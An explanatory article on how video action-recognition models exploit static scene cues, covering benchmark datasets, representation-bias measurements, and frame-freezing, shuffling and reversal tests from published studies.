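# Static scene shortcuts in action recognition, and how to verify that a model learned the intended concept

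## How a video model can name an action without seeing it

Action recognition is the task of naming what a person is doing in a video clip. The usual method is to train a neural network on many thousands of hand-labelled clips, then test it on clips held back from training. The place, objects or clothing in a single frame often reveal the action, so a network can score well by learning to rely on those and ignore the movement, which its designers did not intend.

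*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a man singing on a baseball field. A network that relies heavily on the scene may label the clip "playing baseball". Readers can try the same shortcut on four videos in the paper, in which a block hides the person but the surroundings still make each action easy to guess.

### The task and its score

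The network in such a system is a classifier. Its designers fix a list of N labels in advance, and for each clip the network computes one number per label, z₁ to z_N. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are all positive and add up to one. The network outputs the label with the highest probability, even if no label on the list fits the clip.

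Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one clip is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y. The loss depends only on this probability, so a network that reaches p_y = 0.9 by recognizing the grass has the same loss as one that reaches it by recognizing the swing of the bat.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test clips for which the model's most probable label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five most probable. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) prefer top-5 for their dataset in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, because a clip can show two listed actions, such as texting while driving, but carry only one label. Scores also depend on how much of each video the model processes. In *Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition*,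 Chen, Panda and colleagues distinguish clip-level accuracy, which uses one pass over one set of frames, from video-level accuracy, which combines several passes over the same video and is usually higher.

### Five datasets

Most of the evidence on static cues comes from five collections of clips. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, averaging about seven seconds each. Sports and playing musical instruments make up a large part of the collection, alongside actions such as applying lipstick or mopping a floor. The clips are less varied than their number suggests. Kay and colleagues count about 2,500 source videos, and seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair in the same video.

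HMDB51 is older and about half the size. For *HMDB* (2011), Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues cut 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films and web videos (Serre Lab's official *HMDB51* page now lists 6,849). The actions include smiling, chewing, sitting down and climbing stairs. They wanted, in part, to get away from sports collections because they had already noticed that most sports are tied to a location, such as ball games to grass, swimming to water and skiing to snow.

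Kinetics-400 is the main benchmark. It has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, in 400 classes that range from shaking hands to playing the trombone. Fewer clips remain available as videos disappear from YouTube. Every class had at least 400 clips at release, but Smaira, Carreira and colleagues counted only 303 in the smallest class by October 2020 (*A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, 2020).

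Kay and colleagues found their clips by searching YouTube titles, running image classifiers over individual frames, and cutting ten seconds around the highest-scoring frames. Crowd workers then confirmed that the action was there. Kay and colleagues were not much concerned about using image classifiers, because each clip holds hundreds of other frames whose appearance and motion can vary. That addresses variety within clips, but the procedure still favours clips with at least one frame from which the action can be recognised as a still picture.

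*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset whose labels were written before its videos were filmed. Crowd workers chose their own objects and filmed themselves acting out sentence templates from a list of 174, such as "Dropping something into something", in clips of two to six seconds. The researchers expected networks to predict the label from the object, the hand position or camera shake instead of the action. To make this harder, they grouped actions that look nearly alike and, for some actions, added a pretended version, such as "pretending to put something behind something" alongside "putting something behind something".

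*On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) describes the second version of the dataset, which keeps the 174 classes and has 220,847 clips. Researchers have continued to use it for much larger networks. *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) includes it among the tests for models of up to 22 billion parameters, which receive 16 frames, or a little over two and a half seconds of video.

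Diving48 covers only competitive diving. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) introduced it with 18,404 clips of 48 types of dive. Each class combines a take-off, a number of somersaults, a number of twists and a flight position, and some classes differ only in the number of somersaults. By design, the board, pool and spectators look much the same throughout. The labels have since been revised, so older and newer scores may not be comparable. According to its *Preparing Diving48* page, the widely used toolkit MMAction2 downloads only the second version, for correctness.

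### How networks take in time

A frame-by-frame network applies an image network to each frame separately and averages the results. The average does not depend on the order of the frames, so Kay and colleagues point out that such a model cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it. One remedy is to feed the frame features into an LSTM, a recurrent layer that processes them in order and updates a running state at each step.

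A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over the clip in height, width and time. A filter that covers three by three pixels in three successive frames can respond to an edge moving to the right. But it can also learn equal weights for the three frames, in which case it averages them and ignores their order. The input often covers only a short time. The 3D network that Kay and colleagues trained takes 16 frames, or 0.64 seconds. At test time it runs on successive 16-frame pieces and averages the scores, so frame order can affect the result only within a piece.

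Two-stream networks get motion as a separate input. Software computes optical flow, which records how far and in what direction the image content at each pixel moved between consecutive frames. One network takes a single colour frame, another takes a stack of ten flow fields, and the system averages their predictions. Flow discards colour and most texture, but it still shows the outline of a moving person or object and any movement of the camera.

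A video transformer cuts the clip into small patches, or into short blocks that span a few frames, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights that the network computes from the tokens' content. Attention by itself does not depend on the tokens' order, so designers add a code for position and time to each token. Blocks that span several frames also capture the order of events within them. Attention can directly combine a patch from the first second with one from the last, which a small 3D filter cannot do.

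A video-language model is a language model that also takes video frames as input and answers questions about them. Usually, an image or video encoder turns a sample of frames into tokens, a small connecting network converts these into the format of the language model's word tokens, and the language model processes them in sequence with the question. The order of the frame tokens indicates time, sometimes with the help of timestamps. The model misses whatever happens between two sampled frames, unless the encoder takes in short runs of neighbouring frames. The model answers in free text or chooses among options, and it can also use the wording of the question as a cue.

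These designs determine what a network can register, but what it actually registers also depends on the training data. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares attention maps for the same transformer, MotionFormer, on the same cutting video after training on different datasets. After training on Kinetics-600, a larger version of Kinetics-400, the maps highlight the ginger, garlic and coriander. After training on Something-Something v2, they follow the path of the knife. This is a single motivating example, and attention maps are weak evidence of what determines a model's answer.

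### Static cues and shortcuts

A static cue is information available in a single frame, such as the place, an object, clothing or a pose. Dynamic information, such as movement, speed and order, exists only across several frames. Li and colleagues divide dynamic information into short-term motion, which two frames can show, and longer dynamics. Long jump and triple jump, for example, share a background and consist of the same running and jumping, but differ in the order of these movements.

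Pose is a static cue, so a classifier can rely on a person's body without using any movement. Kuehne and colleagues marked 14 joints by hand in clips of nine sports actions and found that joint positions from single frames were enough to identify the action more than 98% of the time.

The intended concept is what the designers want the model's answer to depend on, in this case the action being performed. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but that the designers did not intend the model to use. Static bias is a model's reliance on static cues when it should rely on the action. Researchers call this background bias when the cue comes from the place, and foreground bias when it comes from objects, clothing or the person's appearance. Li and colleagues give examples of both. A basketball court or a soccer field distinguishes "basketball dunk" from "soccer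 juggling", a piano identifies "playing piano" because no other class in UCF101 has one, and uniforms identify "military marching".

Representation bias is a property of a dataset and measures how far a given kind of information suffices to predict the labels. Static bias is a property of a trained model, which may not use a shortcut that the dataset contains.

Li and colleagues also insist that such biases are not wrong in themselves. If detecting people helps to recognise some actions, a system should detect people, and a basketball court is good evidence of basketball. But these biases limit what one can conclude from a score. If a combination of object detectors could solve an action dataset, judging by the score alone would lead to the conclusion that action recognition is just object recognition.

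### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal a shortcut

Suppose that 1,000 test clips come from baseball fields and that 980 of them show baseball. A model that answers "playing baseball" whenever it detects the field scores 98% on these clips. A model that recognizes the throwing and batting might also score 98%, so accuracy can't distinguish the two. The first model's 20 errors, on clips of singers, joggers and groundskeepers, look like ordinary mistakes. Telling the models apart requires clips of other actions on baseball fields or of baseball played elsewhere, and these are rare in the test set for the same reason that they were rare in training.

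Dataset builders do guard against a narrower problem, the memorising of particular videos. *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) describes how the clips of each UCF101 class come in 25 groups that share features such as background or actors, and how the three standard splits keep each group entirely in either training or test. HMDB51 has no source video in both training and test, and Goyal and colleagues kept each crowd worker's clips within one split. Under these rules, the basketball courts in the test clips are new to the model, but it can still use the presence of a court to predict the label "basketball".

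More data of the same kind does not help either. Li and colleagues compare the situation to a researcher who can only get coins that land heads 30% of the time. More tosses bring the estimate closer to 0.3, not to the 0.5 that holds for most coins. Kay and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity in Kinetics. Their classifier seemed to do better on adults wrestling in a ring than on children wrestling at home, and they could not tell whether age or the scene was the deciding factor.

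The clip of the singer on the baseball field is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, for a model whose training clips of baseball fields almost all show baseball. A shortcut shows up on clips like this, or when someone deliberately alters the input.

### Four things that "understands motion" can mean

Claims that a model understands motion, or models time, can refer to at least four abilities.

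1. Using more than one frame. The model combines evidence from several frames, perhaps because an object is hidden in one and visible in the next. Averaging is enough for this.
2. Using the order of frames. The answer depends on which frame follows which, so it can change when someone shuffles them.
3. Using the direction of time. The model can tell a clip from the same clip played backwards. Something-Something demands this with pairs such as "moving something from left to right" and "moving something from right to left".
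4. Using the person's movement. The answer depends on how the body, or the hand and what it holds, moves, and not on some other change in the picture.

Results from Mahdisoltani and colleagues help separate the benefit of seeing more frames from the benefit of seeing them in order. On Something-Something v2, VGG16, a standard image network, reached 13.3% accuracy from the middle frame alone and 17.6% when it averaged its predictions over 48 frames. With an LSTM reading the frames in sequence, accuracy rose to 31.7%. Reading the frames in sequence seems to have helped much more than having more of them, but an LSTM can also combine frames more flexibly than averaging does, so part of its gain may have nothing to do with order.

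A model can use the order of frames without using the direction of time. The amount of change between neighbouring frames shows how fast something moves or how regularly it repeats. Playing the clip backwards doesn't alter this cue, but shuffling the frames destroys it.

The person's movement is the hardest of the four to establish, because other things also move. Kuehne and colleagues found camera motion in about 60% of the HMDB51 clips. If people tend to pan in a certain way when they film a runner, a model that has learned the pan will fail on shuffled clips and may fail on reversed ones, just as a model that follows the runner's legs would. Waving, however, looks much the same forwards and backwards, so a model can rely entirely on the person's movement and still be unaffected when the clip is reversed.

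## How much of each dataset can be solved without motion

Researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts before they train an action recognition model on it. They remove the motion, the person or the order of the frames, and measure how many clips a classifier or a human viewer can still label correctly. A high score means the remaining information is enough to predict most of the labels.

### Representation bias as a number

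Li and colleagues express representation bias as a number. Take a dataset D and a representation φ, which is one kind of information extracted from the videos, such as features of the scene. The bias of D towards φ is

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

Here M(D, φ) is the highest accuracy any algorithm can reach from φ alone, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of zero means predictions from φ are no better than guessing. If a dataset has N equally common classes, random guessing has an accuracy of 1/N, so the bias cannot exceed log N.

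Choi and colleagues apply the formula to scenes in UCF101. The scene features come from ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on photographs of 365 types of place (the Places365 dataset). The network converts each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier learns to predict the action from weighted sums of these numbers. It labels 59.7% of the clips correctly, compared with 1.0% for guessing. Using natural logarithms, B = log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09, not far below the maximum of log 101 = 4.62. Li and colleagues average the classifier's scores over 25 frames of each clip, so the order of the frames cannot affect the result.

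They made the same measurement on eight datasets and added two more image networks, one trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and one on 204 attributes of people. The table gives the object and scene biases for five of the datasets. KTH is an early collection of six actions filmed under controlled conditions. The accuracies were calculated from the published biases and chance levels by inverting the bias formula, which gives M = M_rnd × e^B.

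| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Accuracy from object features | Scene bias | Accuracy from scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 74% | 1.39 | 68% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 47% | 2.92 | 37% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 76% | 4.09 | 60% |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 4.51 | 23% | 3.96 | 13% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 9% | 1.26 | 7% |

Li and colleagues find that Kinetics, the largest of the eight datasets, is also the most biased, and that bias tends to rise with the number of classes. Part of that rise comes from the measure itself, whose maximum is log N for N classes. The datasets rank differently by accuracy. Object features are enough to label about three quarters of UCF101 correctly but less than a quarter of Kinetics. Still frames are enough for 74% of the clips in KTH but only 9% in Diving48, although Li and colleagues call the biases of these two datasets equivalent.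 The bias measures how far a cue improves on guessing, so estimating how much of a benchmark score could come from static cues also requires the accuracy.

Both numbers are lower limits, because the definition is based on the best possible algorithm and Li and colleagues tried only one, a linear classifier on features from networks that had never trained on the action labels. They also cite a stronger result of 85.1% on UCF101, which the colour-image part of the Temporal Segment Network reached from three frames after training on the action labels.

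The features are also less specific than their names. The frames still contain the person, so a network trained on places may pick up a pose or a racket, and a network trained on objects may pick up the lawn. Li and colleagues found that each dataset has similar amounts of object, scene and people bias, and they suspect that the three depend on one another. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) proposes a way to separate them. Language models and vision-language models describe only one category of content in each video, such as the visible objects. A classifier that receives only a list of objects cannot see the background or the person's pose, but some of that information could still leak in if the action influences which objects the describing model lists.

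Whether static cues suffice also depends on which classes appear together. Li and colleagues drew three classes at random from UCF101, repeated this ten times, and found an average object bias of 1.08. The maximum for three classes is log 3 = 1.10, so object features separated them almost perfectly. When they searched for the three classes with the lowest object bias, the figure was 0.55 in UCF101 and 0.00, or chance, in HMDB51. In ActivityNet, another large collection of web videos, the search returned hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, all household jobs. The search required too much computation to run for more than three classes at a time.

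### Recognising actions with the person removed

Blacking out the person is a more direct way to find out what the surroundings reveal. In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) took a two-stream network trained on ordinary UCF101 clips and, without retraining it, tested it on clips with the centre of every frame blacked out. They also ran the reverse test, in which only the centre remained visible.

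| Visible part of the frame | Colour frames | Optical flow | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 74.86% | 80.33% | 84.30% |
| Centre only | 51.26% | 40.50% | 56.91% |
| Surroundings only | 45.33% | 26.80% | 47.42% |

With the centre blacked out, the network still labelled 47.42% of the clips correctly, only 9.49 percentage points fewer than when it saw only the centre. These figures total more than 100%, so the network must recognise some clips from either part alone. Most of the information it uses from the surroundings comes from the colour frames. The 26.80% accuracy from optical flow may reflect camera movement or limbs that extend beyond the black area.

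The black area covers a fixed region instead of following the person, and by He and colleagues' count it removed the person only partly in 1,114 of the 3,783 test videos (29.45%). These clips probably raise the 47.42% accuracy. Other features of the test lower it. The network was not trained on clips with a black centre, and might have extracted more from the surroundings if it had been. The black area also hides static cues close to the person, such as a guitar. The accuracy figure is therefore a rough estimate, but it is far above the 1% that guessing would give.

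### People watching shuffled frames

Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, in *Only Time Can Tell*, used human viewers to find which classes require temporal information. They chose people over a network because a network might fail on a class simply because it is hard, and because nobody knows in advance how well a given network uses temporal information. They shuffled each clip's frames instead of showing a single frame, which would have removed most of the clip's appearance along with its motion.

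Shuffled clips are uncomfortable to watch, and viewers tend to see movement between successive frames that never happened. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues therefore showed successive frames alternately in the left and right halves of the picture, keeping the other half black. This cancels the impression of movement, and the clip looks like a slide show.

They showed 15 to 30 videos per class from Kinetics and Something-Something to a set of 20 annotators. Hundreds of possible answers would have been too many to remember, so the annotators chose from 5 to 15 related ones. For a clip of barbecuing, for example, the alternatives were other kinds of food preparation. To be selected, a class had to meet two conditions:

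- Annotators recognised it more than 70% of the time in unshuffled clips, which indicates that the class names were clear.
- Shuffling lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points in Kinetics, or more than 60 in Something-Something.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues also included classes that had caused confusion more than 20% of the time, because opening and closing can only be confused if both are on the list.

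The Temporal Dataset contains 35,045 videos from only 50 classes, 32 of the 400 in Kinetics and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. Among the Kinetics classes, shuffling the frames reduced annotators' accuracy most on ski jumping, by 73.33 points, and they confused it with other kinds of skiing. Accuracy on playing cards fell by 66.66 points because the shuffled clips looked like people shuffling cards. The clothing, objects and background hardly differ between such similar classes. Annotators could still identify many Something-Something classes from shuffled frames, even though the dataset's designers had worked to separate actions from objects.

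The numbers 32 and 18 are not directly comparable, since Something-Something had the stricter threshold. Some classes may also have been put in the wrong group, because annotators saw few videos of each. In the 2019 preprint, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues list all 50 temporal classes and 50 static ones, for which shuffling reduced annotators' accuracy only slightly. "Lifting up one end of something, then letting it drop down" is on both lists. Long jump is on the static list, although only motion over a longer period distinguishes it from triple jump. A few temporal classes, such as approaching something with the camera, depend on camera movement.

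Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then compared four network designs, testing each with colour frames and with optical flow as input. For each of the eight combinations, they subtracted the accuracy on the static classes from the accuracy on the temporal classes.

| Network | Input | Ordinary accuracy | Temporal minus static accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Colour frames | 57.37% | 3.60 |
| R3D | Colour frames | 56.40% | 5.19 |
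| R(2+1)D | Colour frames | 56.01% | 4.21 |
| R(2+1)D | Optical flow | 51.53% | 9.50 |
| R3D | Optical flow | 50.24% | 7.36 |
| I3D | Optical flow | 49.00% | 6.29 |
| R2D | Colour frames | 41.14% | 1.13 |
| R2D | Optical flow | 26.87% | 8.74 |

I3D, a 3D convolutional network, has the highest ordinary accuracy with colour frames but ranks seventh of eight on the difference. R(2+1)D, which splits each 3D filter into a spatial and a temporal part, ranks first when it receives optical flow. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues suggest that I3D is biased toward static classes because its filters were initialised from image filters learned on ImageNet. R3D and R(2+1)D were not initialised this way, but they also differ from I3D in design, so the comparison does not show whether initialisation causes the bias.

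The difference is misleading on its own, because poor accuracy on static classes also raises it. R2D, which processes each frame separately, has the second-highest difference when it uses optical flow, despite having the lowest ordinary accuracy. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues therefore also look at accuracy on the temporal classes itself. Across their networks, accuracy on static classes rises closely with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on temporal classes levels off. Ordinary accuracy thus mainly reflects performance on classes that people can recognise without seeing the frames in order.

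The choice of classes also affects what a network learns. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained one R(2+1)D network on 40 temporal classes and another on 40 static classes, then retrained only the last layer of each on ten new classes. The two networks did about equally well on new static classes, but the one trained on temporal classes did much better on new temporal classes.

### Diving48, a dataset built to have no static bias

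Li and colleagues chose competitive diving to minimize static cues, since the setting hardly changes from dive to dive. Many athletes compete, and FINA, the sport's international federation, defines every dive exactly. Li and colleagues downloaded videos of major competitions and cut them into pieces of about a minute. Crowd workers copied the information board that identifies each dive and marked where the dive began and ended. Three workers labeled each dive, and the majority vote decided the label. This produced 16,067 clips for training and 2,337 for testing.

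In the first measurements, still-image features were only a few times more accurate than guessing, which is right about 2% of the time. The accuracy of C3D, a 3D convolutional network, rose from 11.51% with 8 input frames to 27.60% with 64. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the dataset requires a model of dynamics.

Static cues may also explain part of the Diving48 results. The Temporal Segment Network reached 16.77% from colour images alone, almost twice the accuracy of the object features. Bias is defined using the accuracy of the best algorithm, so the static bias of Diving48 is at least log(16.77/2.1), or about 2.1, compared with the 1.48 in the table. The gain from longer inputs may also come partly from static cues, because 64 frames show more of the diver's poses as well as more of the movement.

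Pose matters here because the flight position, such as tuck or pike, is part of the label, and a single frame can show it. Dives 33 and 34 differ only in flight position. A network trained on photographs of objects, places or everyday people may have no features that separate a tuck from a pike, so the bias measurement could easily miss a cue that a network trained on dives can learn.

The split between training and test clips may also be a weakness. Li and colleagues divided each competition's clips between the two sets to avoid favouring particular competitions. The original videos include replays of dives from other angles and at other speeds. Li and colleagues do not say that they kept all views of a dive in the same set, so a model may have been able to recognise a diver or dive from training.

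### Training on shuffled frames

Earlier work suggested that datasets differ in how much they depend on frame order. In *Temporal Reasoning in Videos using Convolutional Gated Recurrent Units*, Dwibedi, Sermanet and Tompson (2018) observed that the correct order does not seem essential for Kinetics and UCF101 and matters more for Something-Something. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on Diving48, training networks on shuffled frames from the start. If researchers shuffle frames only at test time, the clips are unlike anything the network trained on, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. A network trained on shuffled clips can learn to use whatever information the unordered frames contain, so its accuracy is a better measure of how much of the dataset can be solved without frame order.

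Kowal and colleagues used two networks, SlowOnly and FastOnly. SlowOnly receives 8 frames, spaced eight frames apart in the video, and FastOnly receives 32, spaced two apart. They trained one version of each network on normal clips and a second on shuffled clips, with the same settings and starting from weights learned on Kinetics-400. They then tested the second version on shuffled clips and calculated the relative drop, (A_normal − A_shuffled) / A_normal, where A is top-1 accuracy. For example, a fall from 60% to 45% is a relative drop of 25%.

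Both networks lost little on Kinetics-400 and Diving48 and much more on Something-Something v2. Kowal and colleagues show the drops in a bar chart without exact values, so the ranking of the datasets is clear but precise comparisons are not possible. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), an extended version of the study, also concludes that Diving48 is not biased towards dynamics, contrary to its reputation, and that Something-Something v2 is the better test of whether a model can use dynamics.

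That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Kowal and colleagues treat shuffled frames as purely static information, but a set of frames can contain information that no single frame does. A dive with more somersaults may show the diver upside down in more frames, and a network can count those frames in any order. The diver also falls throughout the clip, so a network might use the diver's height above the water to recover the frames' rough order. Kowal and colleagues did not test these possibilities. In the preprint's appendix, they report that networks trained on Diving48 contain a notable number of internal units that fit neither their static nor their dynamic category, and they leave identifying what these units respond to for future work.

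### From the dataset to the model

Object features are enough to classify about 76% of the clips in UCF101, but this does not show what any particular model uses. A model that scores 95% might rely on objects for those clips and on something else for the rest, or it might follow the person's movement in all of them. The experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence about a model, because their network was trained on whole frames and still gave correct answers from the surroundings. It shows that the network can use the surroundings when the centre is missing, but not how much it relies on them when the person is visible.

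A low measured bias does not rule out other shortcuts, because Li and colleagues' procedure only covers the kinds of information that researchers think of beforehand. For Diving48, these were objects, scenes and the attributes of people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible even to list every kind of information that might predict the labels. Four years later, tests with the shuffled clips showed that networks can recognise many of the dives without the correct frame order, and Kowal and colleagues could not say which cue the networks were using.

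## Removing motion or appearance from the input of a trained classifier

Researchers can test whether a trained network needs the motion in a clip by removing the motion and measuring how much the network's accuracy drops. In this ablation test, the network's weights stay fixed and only the test clips change. The drop is A − A′, where A is the accuracy on the original clips and A′ is the accuracy on the altered ones.

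Four alterations are common:

- Freezing repeats one frame for the length of the clip. This removes all dynamic information, but also everything that only the other frames show.
- Frame shuffling keeps the frames and destroys their order. It also adds sudden jumps that ordinary videos do not contain.
- Reversal plays the clip backwards. The frames and the speed of movement stay the same, and only the direction of time changes.
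- Appearance-free videos keep the movement and replace the picture with noise.

If accuracy does not drop, the network did not need the removed information to label these clips, but it may still use that information when it is present. For example, a network might use both the pool and the arm strokes to recognise swimming, although either is enough. Freezing the clip would then not lower accuracy, even though the network responds to the strokes in the original clip.

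A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The network may have relied on the removed cue, but the altered clip is also out-of-distribution, and a network trained only on moving clips can fail on a frozen one for that reason alone.

### Freezing a clip

In 2018, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *What Makes a Video a Video*. They trained C3D, which takes 16 frames at a time, on UCF101 and on Kinetics. It classified 79% of ordinary clips correctly on UCF101 and 47% on Kinetics. When they gave the trained model a single frame repeated 16 times, accuracy fell to 54% and 31%. If the whole drop came from losing motion, then motion would account for about a third of C3D's correct answers.

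Huang and colleagues suspected that much of the drop had other causes. C3D had not trained on motionless clips, and the repeated frame could be uninformative, such as one showing only empty ice in a skating clip. They built a fix for each problem without changing C3D.

To compensate for the missing motion, the researchers trained a generator, a second network that turns one frame into 16. During training, they passed the real and generated clips through C3D, compared its internal activations at several layers, and adjusted the generator to make the two sets of activations more alike. The generator never received the action labels. At test time it receives only one frame, so any motion it adds is a prediction based on how such scenes usually continue. The generated clip does not have to look realistic, and a generator trained to reproduce the actual pixels recovered less accuracy.

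To avoid bad frames, a selector runs each candidate frame through the generator and C3D, then keeps the frame for which C3D gives the highest probability to any single label. The order of the frames does not affect the choice, so the selector adds no information about motion.

On UCF101 the generator reduced the gap from 25 percentage points to 9, and the selector reduced it to 6. On Kinetics the gap shrank from about 15 points to 5, with about 6 points of the reduction coming from the generator and about 4 from the selector. Neither supplied information about how the person in the clip had moved, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input and the choice of frame.

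The remaining gap between one frame and the full clip varies by class. For about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes, one-frame accuracy was within a percentage point of full-clip accuracy. Accuracy fell least for walking with a dog and playing paintball, and most for push-ups and juggling, even though the generator and selector had already raised accuracy on those last two by 25 and 17 points respectively. With four frames, overall accuracy was about the same as with all 16.

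Huang and colleagues describe the 6 and 5 points as an upper bound on the effect of motion, and conclude that C3D did not learn to use motion for the classes without a gap. But this may underestimate how much the generator helps. Given a person in a push-up position, it can add movement around the body, as the published examples show, and C3D may then recognise the action partly from that movement. If so, the experiment shows that a still frame is enough to predict the motion, and C3D could still be using motion.

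The selector also makes the comparison uneven because it keeps the most confident of several predictions for the frozen clip, while the original clip gets only one. Accuracy on moving clips might also rise if C3D could choose among several excerpts. Without the selector, the gap is about 9 points on both datasets.

Huang and colleagues also showed how much several attempts can help, using an "oracle" selector that knew the true label and could pick any frame that led C3D to it. Accuracy was higher than on the original clips, by 11 points on Kinetics. They could see nothing special in the chosen frames and suggested a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that alter a network's answer. The generator is also imperfect, so some of the last 6 points may still come from unfamiliar input. The 6-point figure is a useful estimate, but not a strict bound in either direction.

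Freezing a clip gives a minimum for how many clips a network can label without motion, even if nothing is done to correct for the network's unfamiliarity with still clips. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) took Kinetics-400 clips that four networks had labelled correctly and repeated one frame throughout. The networks still labelled between 62.3% and 69.4% of them correctly.

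Researchers can also freeze only part of a clip. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (*Interpreting video features*, 2020) searched for a small number of frames, in one or more unbroken stretches, that most reduce the network's score for a label when frozen. They compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM and found that I3D depended on shorter events. Because the search looks for the most damaging alteration, it may also find places where freezing merely disrupts the network.

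### Playing clips backwards

Reversing a clip disturbs it less than freezing it, because every frame keeps its neighbours. In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2018), Xie, Sun and colleagues trained I3D on clips in normal order and tested it on clips played forwards and backwards. For comparison, they also trained I2D, the same network with 2D filters, which processes frames almost separately.

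On Kinetics, I3D scored 71.1% whether the frames ran forwards or backwards. I2D scored 67.0% forwards and 67.2% backwards. The 3D filters added about four points regardless of direction. This gain could come from recognizing movements that look much the same both ways, such as waving, or from a better way of combining frames.

On Something-Something, I3D fell from 45.8% to 15.2% when clips were played backwards, while I2D scored 34.4% forwards and 35.2% backwards. I3D ended 20 points below I2D, though one might expect it to fall only to about I2D's level if it had lost just the information about direction. The scoring probably explains this gap. A reversed clip of "pushing something from left to right" shows an object moving from right to left, but the test still counts only the old label as correct, so a network that follows the movement is marked wrong.

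Mänttäri and colleagues found the same contrast between datasets when they tested other networks and measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed clips and false alarms. On Something-Something v2, reversing the clips lowered I3D's score from 0.43 to 0.09 and the convolutional LSTM's from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, which has six simple actions, both scores fell by only 0.06.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, checked where the answers go. They took four video encoders, networks pre-trained on unlabelled or captioned video, and kept their weights fixed. On top of each they trained a small classifier on Something-Something v2. They then reversed the test clips and calculated

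DSCS = r_sem × (1 − cos_rev)

Here r_sem is the share of changed answers that switch to an opposite class, and cos_rev measures how similar the encoder's outputs are for the clip and its reverse. The score is high if reversing the clip changes the encoder's outputs a lot and the new answers tend to be opposites of the old ones.

Two versions of V-JEPA, which learns to predict an internal description of hidden parts of a video, scored highest. Their scores were 2.4 times that of VideoMAEv2, which learns to fill in missing pixels, and 9 times that of VideoPrism, whose training includes matching videos with text. VideoPrism changed its answers most often, but its new answers were the least likely to be opposites of the original ones. Two networks can therefore lose accuracy on reversed clips for different reasons, which the usual accuracy figure does not distinguish.

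Alrasheed and colleagues argue that V-JEPA must have learned the direction of time before they added the classifier, because the encoder stayed fixed. The same result could occur if the encoder only records where an object is at each moment and the classifier learns to work out the direction from that.

### Shuffling compared with reversal

*VidConv* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) tested five networks on normal, reversed and shuffled clips. ViC-S, the paper's own network, arranges the features of several frames in a grid and processes them like one large picture. TSM is an image network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames, and the other three are video transformers. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

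| Network | Kinetics-400, normal | Reversed | Shuffled | Something-Something v2, normal | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViC-S | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 25.4 | 40.2 |
| TSM | 71.8 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| TimeSformer | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 59.5 | 28.9 | 46.0 |
| UniFormer | 80.8 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 67.7 | 23.7 | 16.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.6 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

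On Kinetics-400, frame order hardly affected the performance of ViC-S and TimeSformer. On Something-Something v2, ViC-S, TSM and TimeSformer did worse on reversed clips than on shuffled ones, although shuffling destroys more information. This fits the explanation that reversal leads a network to the opposite label, while shuffling only removes reliable evidence of direction.

UniFormer and Swin-B, by contrast, lost more accuracy from shuffling than from reversal on both datasets. On Kinetics-400, shuffling lowered their accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It is unclear from the accuracies whether these models use short movements that survive reversal but not shuffling, or whether the sudden jumps between frames simply disrupt them.

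The size of the drop also depends on the setup. Nguyen and colleagues list an 8-frame TimeSformer that lost 13.5 points on shuffled Something-Something v2 clips. *Time Is MattEr* (2022) reports that with 64 frames, shuffling reduced TimeSformer's accuracy by only 6.9%. An average can also hide differences between classes. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) reports that shuffling greatly reduced accuracy on Something-Something overall, but slightly improved it for a few classes with little motion, such as placing something on a slope where it stays put.

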